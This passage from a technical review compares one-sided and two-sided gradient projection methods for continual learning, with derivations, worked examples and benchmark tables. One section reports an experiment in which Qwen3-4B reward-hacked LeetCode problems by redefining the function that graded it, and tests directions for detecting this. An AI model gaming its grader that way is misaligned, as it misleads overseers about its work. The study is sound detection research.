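*Continuous Subspace Optimization for Continual Learning* (2025) extends this to a whole task. The total weight change is a sum of such terms, so it also maps every old input to zero.

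For example, suppose a layer has two inputs, one output and weights (2, 1). On the old input (1, 1), the output is 3. A new example has the input (1, 0) and δ = 1, so its gradient is (1, 0). Removing the component along (1, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5), and a step with a learning rate of 1 gives the weights (1.5, 1.5). The output on the new input drops from 2 to 1.5. The output on the old input is still 3, even after such a large step, because the result is exact and not a first-order estimate.

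Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning*, prove that the result holds for the whole network. If the first layer's outputs on old data do not change, the second layer receives the same inputs, and so on up to the final output. This requires everything between the layers to stay fixed too. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, use no bias terms and train the batch-normalization parameters, which rescale a layer's signals, only on the first task. The argument also covers convolutional layers, which amount to multiplying small image patches by a weight matrix.

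In layer-wise methods, the sign of an overlap doesn't show whether an update is harmful, because the overlap is with a stored input, which is not the gradient of any loss. The inputs x and −x impose the same constraint. This constraint preserves the layer's response to old inputs, including any mistakes. If the stored inputs came from prompts that bring out an unwanted behavior, the constraint would preserve that behavior too.

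Orthogonal weights modification (OWM), by Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*, multiplies each layer's update by

P = I − A(AᵀA + αI)⁻¹Aᵀ

where the columns of A are the old inputs and α is a small positive constant that keeps the matrix inverse stable. With α = 0 and independent columns, this is exact removal. Otherwise a fraction α/(s + α) of each protected component survives, where s is the total squared length of the old inputs along that direction. With α = 1 and s = 9, a tenth gets through.

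OWM doesn't have to store A. It starts from P = I/α and updates P after each task, using the mean input x̄ of every batch:

P ← P − (P x̄ x̄ᵀ P) / (1 + x̄ᵀ P x̄)

The result differs from the formula above only by a constant factor, which adjusting the learning rate can offset. But averaging the inputs may lose directions. A batch with inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) has the mean (1, 0), so the projection still allows weight changes along (0, 1), even though they alter both outputs. *Adaptive Orthogonal Projection for Continual Learning* (2022) reports an error in OWM's mathematical derivation and proposes a method to correct it.

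Adam-NSCL, the null-space method of Wang and colleagues, stores XᵀX divided by the number of examples, where the rows of X are a layer's old inputs. A vector v satisfies Xv = 0 exactly when XᵀXv = 0, because vᵀXᵀXv is the squared length of Xv. The smaller matrix XᵀX therefore has the same null space as X, which is the set of directions in which the old inputs have no component. For a layer with 512 inputs, the stored matrix has 262,144 entries, however many tasks there are.

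They project the finished update from the Adam optimizer instead of the raw gradient, so that the optimizer can't undo the projection. In the two-input example, if the optimizer doubled the step for the first weight after the projection, the update would be proportional to (1, −0.5) and would change the output on the old input.

### How singular value decomposition picks the subspace

Real inputs are noisy and usually have at least a small component in every direction. Protecting all directions would freeze the layer, so practical methods protect only the most important ones.

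Gradient Projection Memory (GPM), by Saha and colleagues, runs a random sample of training examples through the network after each task and collects each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix R. Singular value decomposition of R then finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the inputs' total squared length, or energy, lies along each. This amount is the square of the direction's singular value. GPM protects the fewest directions that together hold at least a share ε of the total energy.

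Suppose the singular values are 10, 5, 2 and 1. Their squares, the energies, are 100, 25, 4 and 1, which total 130. The first two directions hold 96.2% of the energy and the first three hold 99.2%, so a threshold of 0.95 protects two directions and a threshold of 0.99 protects three.

After training on the next task, GPM subtracts the part of that task's inputs that lies in the protected subspace and decomposes the remainder. It then adds new directions until the old and new ones together capture the required share of the energy in the new task's inputs. GPM therefore stores directions that the tasks have in common only once.

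The threshold reintroduces some interference. If 1% of the energy lies outside the protected subspace, the unprotected part of an old input is typically 10% as long as the whole input, since length is the square root of energy. Rare inputs can be much less protected, which matters for behaviors that appear only on unusual inputs. Suppose 99 old inputs equal (1, 0) and one equals (0, 1). The first direction holds 99% of the energy, so a threshold of 0.99 leaves the (0, 1) input completely unprotected.

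Wang and colleagues instead start from the smallest singular value and allow updates only in directions whose singular values are at most a fixed multiple of it. In a pretrained image network with a multiple of 50, these directions held less than 5% of the energy in every layer.

Later methods use the same idea in other settings. *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (2026) applies the projection with a threshold of 0.99 to models that handle both images and text. *KUDA* (2026) uses the same null-space theorem to make language models unlearn chosen knowledge. *Learning in the Null Space* (2026) builds the constraint into the layer by making each update the product of a frozen matrix of low-energy input directions and a small trainable matrix, so training can't leave the open subspace.

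### How capacity runs out

Protecting k independent directions in a space of d dimensions leaves d − k dimensions for learning. For OGD, d is the number of parameters, and 200 gradients per task would fill 90,000 dimensions after 450 tasks. In the layer-wise methods, d is the number of inputs to a layer, which is far smaller. Each protected direction also restricts learning more, because it constrains every row of the weight matrix.

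Suppose a layer has 100 inputs and each task's inputs span 30 directions. In one sequence, the tasks share as few directions as the layer allows. In another, every task after the first has 20 of its 30 directions in the already protected subspace.

| Task | Unrelated tasks: protected before training | Unrelated tasks: own directions still free | Overlapping tasks: protected before training | Overlapping tasks: own directions still free |
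|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 60 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| 4 | 90 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 60 | 10 |

Unrelated tasks use up the layer's directions faster than overlapping ones. The model learns the first three unrelated tasks without restriction, can use only a third of the fourth's directions, and cannot change the layer at all for the fifth. Overlapping tasks use up the layer's directions only after the eighth task, but for every task after the first, the model can use only a third of the task's directions.

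Saha and colleagues found that five largely unrelated image datasets used up 78% of the gradient space, and they note that the network can learn nothing new once the memory is full. Zeng and colleagues measure a layer's remaining capacity by the rank of P, which falls as tasks add new directions. When that capacity runs out, they suggest raising α, gradually forgetting old inputs, or adding layers.

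Projection hinders learning more on a task that overlaps with earlier ones, because a task's gradient is a combination of its own inputs. If those inputs lie in the protected subspace, projection removes the whole gradient, no matter how many other dimensions are free. *TRGP* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a second task that reverses the sign of every input but keeps the labels. Both tasks have the same input subspace, so the projected gradient is zero and the weights stay at W, the first task's solution, although the second task requires −W. Projection removes nothing when the two input subspaces are orthogonal.

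In that example the tasks conflict, because no single weight matrix suits both. But projection also stops learning when the tasks agree. Suppose a layer has one weight, and the input and target are both 1. Training on the first task stopped at a weight of 0.8. A second task with the same input and target would push the weight toward 1, which would help both tasks. A one-sided rule would allow this update, but a two-sided layer-wise rule keeps the weight at 0.8.

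### Letting some updates back in

The name TRGP is short for "trust region gradient projection". For each layer, it looks for old tasks whose input subspace contains a large share of the new gradient and keeps the closest one or two. It then adds a small trainable matrix Q for each selected task. If the columns of B span the old task's inputs, the new task uses the weights

W + WBQBᵀ − WBBᵀ

This replaces the part of W that acts on the old subspace with a version that Q has rescaled or mixed. In the reversed-input example, Q = −I turns W into −W on that subspace, as the second task requires. The old task still uses W without this Q.

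TRGP selects tasks by the length of the projected gradient, which is the same for g and −g, so the selection isn't a one-sided test. TRGP still removes the whole protected component from updates to the shared weights. The model can adapt to the new task, but training on it can't improve performance on the old one through the old task's subspace.

Scaled gradient projection, by Saha and Roy (2023), in *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection*, softens the removal. It gives each protected direction an importance between 0 and 1,

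λᵢ = (α + 1)σᵢ / (ασᵢ + σₘₐₓ)

where σᵢ is the direction's singular value, σₘₐₓ is the largest one and α is a number the developer sets. It then multiplies the gradient's component along that direction by 1 − λᵢ. For singular values of 10, 5 and 2 and α = 1, the importances are 1, 0.67 and 0.33, so nothing passes along the first direction, a third passes along the second and two thirds along the third. As α grows, all importances approach 1 and the method becomes GPM. Importances also add up over tasks, to a maximum of 1, so directions that many tasks use gradually close.

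This method has no sign test either, because it shrinks helpful and harmful components by the same factor. *Visual Prompt Tuning in Null Space for Continual Learning* (2024) does the same by mixing the projection matrix with the identity matrix. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) also varies the strength of the constraint.

CUBER does restore a sign test. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Not-Forgetting*, store each old task's loss gradient, as it stood at the end of that task, along with its input subspace. For each layer and old task, CUBER distinguishes three cases:

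- If less than half of the new gradient's length lies in the old subspace, it removes that part.
- If at least half lies there but the old and new gradients conflict, it also removes that part, and adds a matrix Q as in TRGP.
- If at least half lies there and the gradients agree, it keeps that part, adds a matrix Q and adds a penalty for moving the weights within the old subspace.

CUBER repeats the sign test during training and goes back to removal once the gradients conflict. The test can require a minimum cosine between the gradients, but the main experiments set this to zero, so the test checks only the sign. Its main weakness is the old gradient, which CUBER can't update because it has no old data. That gradient is also small if the network fitted the old task well, and a perfect fit would make it zero, leaving no direction to compare.

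The table applies these rules to the two gradients from the first worked example. The protected direction is (1, 0), the old loss rises along it, and scaled gradient projection gives it an importance of 2/3.

| Method | Agreeing gradient (3, 4) | Conflicting gradient (−3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| one-sided rule | (3, 4) | (0, 4) |
| GPM | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| TRGP, shared weights | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| scaled gradient projection | (1, 4) | (−1, 4) |
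| CUBER, before the penalty | (3, 4) | (0, 4) |

Scaled gradient projection lets the old loss rise by η on every conflicting step, and these increases add up if the conflict persists. CUBER matches the one-sided rule here only because the old subspace has a single dimension. If the subspace also contained (0, 1), a conflict would make CUBER remove the entire gradient, while the one-sided rule would still return (0, 4).

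## In theory, when is each design the better one?

With exact gradients and very small steps, the one-sided rule is never worse than the two-sided rule. It makes at least as much progress on the task and leaves the protected quantity P no higher than the two-sided rule does. Real training breaks most of the proof's assumptions, though, and some of the resulting errors hurt the one-sided rule more.

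### The case for the one-sided rule

Let S be the set of edited gradients u that satisfy a·u = 0 for every reference gradient a, and let C be the set that satisfy a·u ≥ 0. C contains S, so Singh and colleagues call the equality constraint a stricter surrogate for the inequality. Both sets are cones, meaning any nonnegative multiple of an allowed vector is also allowed. For either set, let u be the point nearest to the original gradient g.

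1. Every multiple tu with t ≥ 0 is allowed, and none lies closer to g than u itself. The squared distance ‖g − tu‖² is therefore smallest at t = 1, where its derivative, −2(g − u)·u, must be zero. Hence g·u = ‖u‖².
2. It follows that ‖g − u‖² = ‖g‖² − 2g·u + ‖u‖² = ‖g‖² − ‖u‖². The closer u lies to g, the longer it is.
3. C contains S, so the one-sided solution u₁ lies at least as close to g as the two-sided solution u₂. Then ‖u₁‖² ≥ ‖u₂‖², and so g·u₁ ≥ g·u₂.

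To first order, the one-sided rule therefore reduces the task loss at least as fast as the two-sided rule, and leaves no protected quantity higher than the two-sided rule would. With several reference gradients, this holds for exact projection, as in GEM, but not for clipping against each one in turn.

The one-sided rule's advantage grows with the size of the protected subspace. Suppose the reference gradients are orthogonal to each other, 30% of the task gradient's squared length lies in their span, and each overlap is as likely to be positive as negative. The two-sided rule then loses 30% of first-order task progress, while the one-sided rule loses 15% on average. The difference is small when there is only one reference gradient and it is nearly orthogonal to the task gradient.

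The proof compares single steps from the same parameters, so it doesn't guarantee a better result at the end of training. It also assumes that a fall in P is harmless, which is false if P is an output that should keep its value.

### How noise turns the one-sided rule into a push

Training estimates g from small batches, so its overlap with a varies from step to step. The effect on P follows from a few assumptions. Rescale a to length 1, and let z = a·g be the overlap on one batch. Assume that a is exact and constant, and that each step draws z independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The one-sided rule keeps the positive values of z and replaces the negative ones with zero, so the mean overlap after the edit is

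E[max(z, 0)] = ∫₀^∞ z e^(−z²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) dz = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

P therefore falls by about 0.4ησ per step, although the task does not tend to lower it. The table shows how this adds up, in units of ησ.

| Rule | Mean change in P, 100 steps | Standard deviation | Mean change in P, 10,000 steps | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no edit | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| one-sided | −40 | 5.8 | −3,990 | 58 |
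| two-sided | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The factor 0.4 comes from the normal distribution, but for any distribution symmetric around zero, the drift is half the average absolute overlap. Noise can even outweigh a real conflict. If the mean of z is −σ, unedited training raises P by ησ per step, but the one-sided rule lowers it by about 0.08ησ.

Wu and Hong (2026), in *AcrossVAM2.0*, trained a video generator with 5 billion parameters on its usual loss and an additional loss for tracking points between frames. Over the last 100 steps of three runs, the overlap between the two gradients averaged close to zero, with a mean cosine between −0.004 and +0.002, yet the gradients conflicted in 41% to 58% of steps. *PiKE* reports near-orthogonal task gradients in large-scale language-model training, which suggests that overlaps near zero are common there too.

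The drift arises because the one-sided rule is nonlinear, so the average of the edited gradients differs from the edited average gradient. A two-sided rule with a fixed direction is linear and adds no such bias. *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap* (2026) describes the same kind of bias in MGDA, which some versions counter with ever larger batches. For the one-sided rule, quadrupling the batch size halves σ and therefore the drift. However, *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) warns that increasing the batch size may be infeasible in reinforcement learning, where each gradient needs fresh trial runs of the model.

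Whether the drift is useful depends on P. If P scores an unwanted behavior, so that lower is better, the drift suppresses the behavior without harming the task to first order, provided that a stays accurate. If P should stay at a particular value, the drift pushes it below that value. Suppose an old output should remain at 1 and its gradient has length 1. With η = 0.01 and σ = 1, a one-sided rule lowers the output by 0.004 per step, so it reaches zero after about 250 steps.

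The gradient of a loss vanishes at the minimum and reverses beyond it, but the weight score of Gilligan-Lee and colleagues is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere. A one-sided rule could therefore keep lowering the score until the model lost whatever useful content it had along that direction before fine-tuning.

### Small samples and old gradients

A developer usually computes the reference gradient on a small sample. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) compared gradients from 200 examples with gradients from 1,000 examples on 100 vision tasks and found a mean cosine of 0.847. At that value, a step at right angles to the small-sample gradient can have a cosine anywhere from -0.53 to 0.53 with the larger-sample gradient. Both designs allow such steps. The one-sided rule also lets the model move down the small-sample gradient. If that gradient comes from the same examples throughout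 training, this amounts to training on them, and the model may overfit them.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, measured how far such an improvement carries over. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model, to label movie reviews with code letters, and applied a one-sided constraint to every parameter step. Twelve old examples supplied the reference gradient, and another 12 served as a test. The change in test loss, averaged over eight runs, breaks down as follows:

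| Source of the change | Change in old loss |
|---|---|
| movement along the protected examples' gradient | −0.52 |
| difference between the protected and test gradients | +0.46 |
| out-of-date reference gradient | about 0 |
| finite steps, including numerical error | +0.33 |
| total | +0.27 |

The negative first entry is the improvement that the one-sided rule allowed, but the difference between the two sets of examples canceled 89% of it. With 48 protected examples, the total change was close to zero (−0.02), yet the model reproduced only 4.35% of the old answers it had previously given correctly. Ma and colleagues did not test a two-sided constraint, which would have made the first entry zero to within numerical error but would also have changed the path of training.

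Reference gradients also go out of date. Ma and colleagues construct an example with P = ½(x² + y²). Suppose training starts at (1, 0), stores the gradient there and then takes eight steps of length 0.2 in the y direction. Every step is at right angles to the stored gradient, so both rules allow it, but P rises from 0.5 to 1.78. If training recomputed the gradient and turned the step to match each time, P would reach only 0.68. They prove that, when the same examples define both the constraint and the loss, the rise is at most

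½βr(‖s₁‖² + ‖s₂‖² + …)

where the sᵢ are the parameter steps, r is the number of steps between gradient updates, and β limits how fast the gradient can change. The example reaches this limit.

A reversal is a problem only for the one-sided rule. Once the true gradient has turned more than 90 degrees from the stored one, moving down the stored gradient raises P. The one-sided rule still allows that movement, but the two-sided rule blocks all movement along the stored direction.

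It is less clear how much a gradient's age matters in practice. When Ma and colleagues replaced a gradient seven steps old with a fresh one, the immediate change in Mistral's test loss improved by about 0.013, but they found no clear effect on Qwen. Updating the gradient at every step did not significantly improve the path of the old loss over all of training on either model.

### How reliable is the sign of an overlap?

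A one-sided rule needs a direction whose positive end corresponds to harm. Singular value decomposition of a layer's inputs gives directions with arbitrary signs, because it expresses the input matrix as a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, and reversing both uᵢ and vᵢ leaves each term unchanged. A one-sided rule that chose the sign at random would have an even chance of blocking the helpful updates and allowing the harmful ones.

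Decomposing a weight change still leaves the signs of u and v arbitrary, but the matrix uvᵀ is the same whichever pair the algorithm returns. The trial fine-tune of Gilligan-Lee and colleagues moved the weights toward positive uvᵀ, so a one-sided version of their constraint is possible. However, the sign shows only which way the fine-tune moved the weights, not whether that movement was harmful.

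One batch's overlap may have the wrong sign even when the direction is correct. Under the normal assumption, a batch has the right sign only 54% of the time if the true mean overlap is a tenth of σ. Reaching 95% would take batches about 270 times as large.

Having several directions makes the test harder. A safe test has to use the smallest cosine between the update and the gradients it is checked against. Singh and colleagues instead propose accepting an update unchanged when its largest cosine with a sample of stored gradients exceeds a positive threshold, and they argue that such an update conflicts with none of the sampled gradients. But an update with cosines of 0.9 and −0.3 would pass their test even though it conflicts with the second gradient.

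A 2026 experiment posted online tested how well a signed direction separates cheating from honest work. The researcher used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on LeetCode programming problems. The model could cheat by redefining the function that graded its solutions, a form of reward hacking. The researcher built hacking directions from pairs of hacking and clean solutions, some written by hand and some generated by the model. For comparison, the researcher also built a placebo direction by contrasting vampires with werewolves, and an oracle direction using the true labels.

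The table shows how well directions extracted from different parts of the model identified hacking solutions. Each score is an F-beta score with beta = 0.5, which combines precision (the share of flagged solutions that are hacks) and recall (the share of hacks flagged), giving more weight to precision. A perfect classifier scores 1. The residual stream is the running internal state passed between the model's layers, and LoRA is a small trainable adapter added to frozen weights.

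| Direction | Residual stream | Weight gradients | LoRA subspace | Adapter output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hand-written pairs | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| model-generated pairs | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| placebo | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| oracle | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Weight gradients are the closest match to gradient projection. For weight gradients, the best label-free direction scored 0.44, only slightly above the placebo's 0.37, and the hand-written pairs scored below the placebo. The oracle scored only 0.57, so bad labels were not the only problem. At two sites, the oracle scored below the model-generated pairs, which suggests that small differences in the table may be due to chance.

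In an earlier version of the experiment, the model hacked on 32.3% of test problems without intervention, and on none with either the hacking direction or the vampire direction. Most of the hacking examples came from a separate teacher model, so either direction could separate the teacher's solutions from the model's own without detecting hacking.

The study was about gradient routing, which trains an unwanted behavior into a part of the model that the developer later deletes. It did not compare one-sided and two-sided projection. Gradient routing must classify individual solutions, whereas a projection rule can test the average gradient of a batch, which removes some of the noise. But averaging doesn't correct a direction that tracks the wrong property. With such a direction, a one-sided rule can let harmful updates through and push the model along an irrelevant axis, while a two-sided rule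 blocks updates both ways along that axis and so adds no push.

### Curvature and finite steps

If P is convex and a is its exact current gradient, a two-sided step can never lower P. A convex function lies on or above its tangent plane, so

P(θ − ηu) ≥ P(θ) − ηa·u = P(θ)

where θ stands for the parameters. Any curvature along the step raises P, and these rises accumulate. The one-sided rule has the same problem on conflicting steps, but the falls on agreeing steps can offset it, and GEM's margin adds a further fall. On the other hand, one-sided steps are at least as long, so their curvature errors can be larger. Two-sided methods that protect a layer's inputs avoid this problem for the inputs they cover.

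Curvature can also bend training toward directions that its first steps avoid. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyze fine-tuning that starts at right angles to the few directions in which a model's safety is most sensitive. In a two-parameter example, suppose the task loss is −y − γxy, the safety loss is ½λx², and training starts from x = y = 0. The first step changes only y, but as y grows, the task gradient starts to push x as well. After a short training time t, y ≈ t and x ≈ ½γt², so the safety loss is about λγ²t⁴/8, which becomes 16 times as large when the training time doubles.

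Springer and colleagues conclude that null-space projection and other first-order defenses cover only the start of training, but their theorem describes training without projection. If a method removes the x component at every step, x stays at zero however strongly γ couples the two parameters. Their argument does apply when a developer checks the angle once and then trains freely, or when the model's sensitive directions rotate during training.

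Their setting also shows a weakness of one-sided constraints. They assume that the original model minimizes the safety loss, so the gradient of that loss is zero at the start and a one-sided rule has no direction to compare the first update against. Moving either way along a sensitive direction raises the loss. A two-sided rule can block both ways from the start, while a one-sided rule with a fresh gradient can act only once the model has begun to move away from the minimum.

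### What the optimizer does after the projection

Momentum averages the current gradient with earlier ones. If the reference gradient a stays fixed, this is safe under either rule, because an average of allowed gradients is also allowed. *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026) makes this point for two-sided projection under Adam. The guarantee fails when the reference gradient changes, or when the momentum contains gradients from before the projection began. *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (Hattler, Liu and Thuerey, 2026) explains that with Adam's default setting, 90% of the momentum comes from past gradients and 10% from the new one, so the step can still conflict after the new gradient has stopped conflicting.

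Adam also divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. This scaling can reintroduce a component along a into a projected gradient, which may raise or lower P. A gradient that agrees with a can still agree after some scaling, but more uneven scaling can make it conflict. For example, (−1, 3) agrees with a = (1, 1), but dividing its second entry by 5 gives (−1, 0.6), which conflicts.

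Hattler and colleagues repair Adam's step by setting to zero every entry whose sign differs from that of the conflict-free gradient and enlarging the rest. On three physics equations, this reduced the network's error by 19% to 28% compared with leaving the step unrepaired. The repair ensures that the step agrees with the combined gradient, but the step may still conflict with an individual task's gradient.

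With a single one-sided constraint, Ma and colleagues found that projecting before Adam protected old behavior far better than projecting the finished step after Adam. In theory, the opposite should hold, because projecting the finished step avoids the scaling problem. Projecting before Adam preserved 97.83% of the old answers, while projecting after it preserved 7.07%, barely more than the 5.43% preserved without any protection. Accuracy on the new task was similar, at 92.0% before Adam and 93.2% after. The model had only 23 old answers to preserve, but the gap was also large on 120 other prompts, at 54.58% before Adam and 3.65% after.

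One possible explanation is the one-sided drift, though the experiment did not isolate the cause. The old loss averaged below its starting value during training in seven of the eight runs that projected before Adam, and above it in all eight runs that projected after it. Retention in the first group also fell to 29.89% early on and later recovered, which required the model to move back toward its old behavior. A two-sided rule makes such a recovery harder because it blocks first-order decreases in the old loss.

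The drift can be stronger under Adam. Under the assumptions of the noise derivation, if the direction a points along a single parameter, the one-sided edit halves the mean square of that parameter's gradient, so Adam divides by σ/√2 instead of σ. The parameter then drifts by 0.4√2η ≈ 0.56η per step, however small σ is.

Adam can also undo partial projection, which removes only a fraction α of the protected component. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, show that Adam's divisor shrinks along with the gradient, which enlarges the step by a factor of up to 1/(1 − α). If the direction is a single parameter, the smaller divisor eventually cancels out the smaller gradient, and the protection disappears. Full removal avoids this because it sets the component to zero, which scaling can't change.

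They trained a language model with 256 million parameters on eight text domains in sequence. With α = 0.5, the measured enlargement was 2.11, against a predicted 2. Forgetting, by their measure, was 12.6 without protection, 11.0 with ordinary partial projection, and 9.1 when they computed Adam's divisor from the unedited gradient. This repair can increase forgetting when tasks overlap strongly, as in one sequence where forgetting rose from 13.2 to 14.1. There, it fell, to 9.4, only when they reduced α as the overlap grew. A similar change also helped under gradient descent with momentum, which has no divisor, so the mechanism doesn't explain the whole gain.

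### Conditions that favor each design

| Condition | Design favored in theory | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| accurate, fresh reference gradient, and lower P is better | one-sided | at least as much task progress, and P can fall |
| noisy overlap averaging zero, and lower P is better | one-sided | the drift lowers P |
| noisy overlap averaging zero, and P should keep its value | two-sided | the one-sided drift overshoots |
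| reference gradient from a few fixed examples | two-sided, unless larger samples are available | a one-sided rule may overfit the examples |
| stored gradient that may have reversed | two-sided | a one-sided rule may allow the harmful direction |
| direction from singular value decomposition of inputs | two-sided | the direction has no natural sign |
| direction from a weight change or labeled pairs | one-sided only after testing the sign | the sign may not track the behavior |
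| P already at its minimum | two-sided, along directions of high curvature | movement either way raises P |
| convex P, finite steps and a fresh gradient | one-sided | falls on agreeing steps can offset curvature |
| task gradient nearly orthogonal to one protected direction | little difference per step | both rules remove little, though one-sided drift can build up |
| Adam rescales the edited gradient | neither | scaling can break either constraint |

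## Which design keeps old tasks better in continual learning?

Continual-learning benchmarks do not show that either design is better at keeping old tasks. In an early direct comparison, one-sided A-GEM and two-sided OGD performed about equally on two datasets and OGD did much better on a third, but the methods also differed in ways other than sidedness. Later studies mostly compare projection with replay, which trains on stored old examples alongside new ones and often outperforms both designs.

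### Early comparisons with A-GEM

Farajtabar and colleagues compared OGD with A-GEM on three sequences of five tasks made from MNIST. In Permuted MNIST, each task uses its own fixed shuffle of the pixels. In Rotated MNIST, the tasks rotate the digits by 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees. In Split MNIST, each task covers two of the ten digits. The network had two hidden layers of 100 units. The table gives accuracy in percent after the last task, with averages over all five tasks.

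| Method | Permuted, task 1 | Permuted, average | Rotated, task 1 | Rotated, average | Split, task 1 | Split, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain training | 60.6 | 79.6 | 62.9 | 83.4 | 88.2 | 94.3 |
| A-GEM (one-sided) | 85.5 | 89.4 | 72.6 | 87.3 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| OGD (two-sided) | 79.5 | 88.4 | 75.6 | 88.3 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| training on all data so far | 93.2 | 91.1 | 92.1 | 93.1 | 99.6 | 99.1 |

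A-GEM was one point ahead on Permuted MNIST and OGD was one point ahead on Rotated MNIST, but both gaps are within the variation between runs. A-GEM learned the newest task slightly better on both Permuted MNIST (93.9% against 92.4%) and Rotated MNIST (94.6% against 93.4%). This fits the theory that a one-sided rule leaves more room for learning, but the gaps are small.

OGD's clear win over A-GEM came on Split MNIST, where A-GEM did slightly worse than plain training. The type of gradient may explain this better than whether the projection is one-sided or two-sided. A-GEM uses loss gradients, which, unlike OGD's logit gradients, shrink on examples the network fits well. A network fits two-digit tasks almost perfectly, so the few stored examples it fits badly determine the direction of A-GEM's reference gradient.

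OGD also stored about 114 times as many numbers as A-GEM. Both had a storage size of 200, but A-GEM stored images of 784 pixels, while OGD stored gradients with about 90,000 entries. OGD needed no old data, but it relied on old gradients, and Farajtabar and colleagues note that it sometimes performed worse than A-GEM at large learning rates.

Saha and colleagues also reported higher accuracy for GPM, their two-sided method, than for the one-sided A-GEM. GPM protects each layer's inputs, so the two methods again differ in what they protect as well as in whether the constraint is one-sided or two-sided.

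Later changes to GPM suggest that two-sided methods can lose accuracy by protecting the wrong directions or by protecting them too strictly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Class Gradient Projection For Continual Learning*, argue that a single decomposition for a whole task can miss directions that matter to one class. They instead build a protected subspace from each class, and report a 2.0% improvement over earlier methods on CIFAR-100. *Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual Learning* (2023) relaxes the constraint and reports accuracy over 1% higher than GPM's on CIFAR-100 and over 3% higher on MiniImageNet, another image dataset.

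### When protecting the first task blocks the last

Singh and colleagues give an example of lost plasticity in a network with one hidden layer of 784 units, which they trained on Split MNIST for two epochs (passes through the data) per task. Their method, Selective Forgetting-Aware Optimization (SFAO), leaves some gradients unchanged and projects others as OGD does. Synaptic intelligence (SI) penalizes changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. The table shows accuracy in percent after all five tasks.

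| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain training | 67.4 | 75.9 | 47.4 | 97.0 | 91.0 | 75.7 |
| OGD | 99.9 | 68.0 | 54.6 | 74.7 | 42.7 | 68.0 |
| SFAO | 93.6 | 79.3 | 47.2 | 95.6 | 86.8 | 80.5 |
| SI | 93.9 | 92.6 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.2 | 97.0 |

OGD did best on the first task, but on average it did worse than using no protection. Its accuracy on task 5 was only 42.7%, less than half that of plain training. No training followed task 5, so the network must have failed to learn it rather than forgotten it.

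OGD blocked only about 0.1% of all directions, so it had not run out of dimensions. Its memory use of 1,442 MB corresponds to about 600 stored gradients, in a network with about 620,000 parameters. Either the new gradients lay largely within that small subspace, or something was wrong with the projection. The OGD formula that Singh and colleagues print subtracts the component along each stored gradient separately, which is correct only if those gradients are perpendicular. With two identical stored gradients, it would subtract the same component twice and so reverse it. Farajtabar and colleagues' version of OGD, which makes the stored gradients perpendicular, reached 99.2% on the last Split MNIST task. Singh and colleagues' result is therefore an example of lost plasticity, but it does not show that two-sided projection must cause it on this dataset.

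SFAO compares each layer's new gradient with a random sample of stored gradients and finds the largest cosine similarity. If this exceeds an upper threshold, which Singh and colleagues varied from 0.80 to 0.95, SFAO accepts the gradient unchanged. If it is negative beyond a tiny tolerance, SFAO discards the update. For values in between, SFAO removes the whole protected component from the gradient.

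SFAO's acceptance test can miss a conflict because it uses the largest cosine rather than the smallest. Suppose the stored gradients are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), and the new gradient is (2, 1). The cosines are 0.89 and −0.18. With a threshold of 0.85, SFAO accepts the gradient, and the second old loss rises by 0.4η. With a threshold of 0.95, it projects and removes the whole gradient, because the two stored gradients span the plane. GEM's exact projection would return (1.76, 1.32). To first order, this keeps 97% of the new task's progress, lowers the first old loss and leaves the second unchanged.

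Sampling does not fix this, because the sample may omit the gradient that the update conflicts with. Singh and colleagues call sampling conservative because a smaller sample can only lower the largest cosine, so SFAO accepts fewer gradients.

SFAO's higher average on Split MNIST may not come from the acceptance rule either. SFAO stored about 65 gradients and OGD stored about 600, so SFAO had a much smaller subspace to remove. The table below shows the average accuracies across all five benchmarks, with the last three rows from WRN-28×10, a large image network.

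| Benchmark | Tasks | Plain training | OGD | SFAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 5 | 75.7 | 68.0 | 80.5 |
| Permuted MNIST | 3 | 80.3 | 80.1 | 79.4 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 5 | 65.6 | 71.5 | 70.4 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 10 | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Split TinyImageNet | 10 | 17.6 | 20.9 | 26.3 |

SFAO was clearly better than OGD on two benchmarks and level or slightly behind on three. On Split CIFAR-100, OGD forgot old tasks rather than losing plasticity. It reached 71.4% on the last task but kept only 10.8% on the first. Singh and colleagues did not include GEM or A-GEM, so these results do not compare a two-sided method with a standard one-sided one.

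### Replay with and without projection

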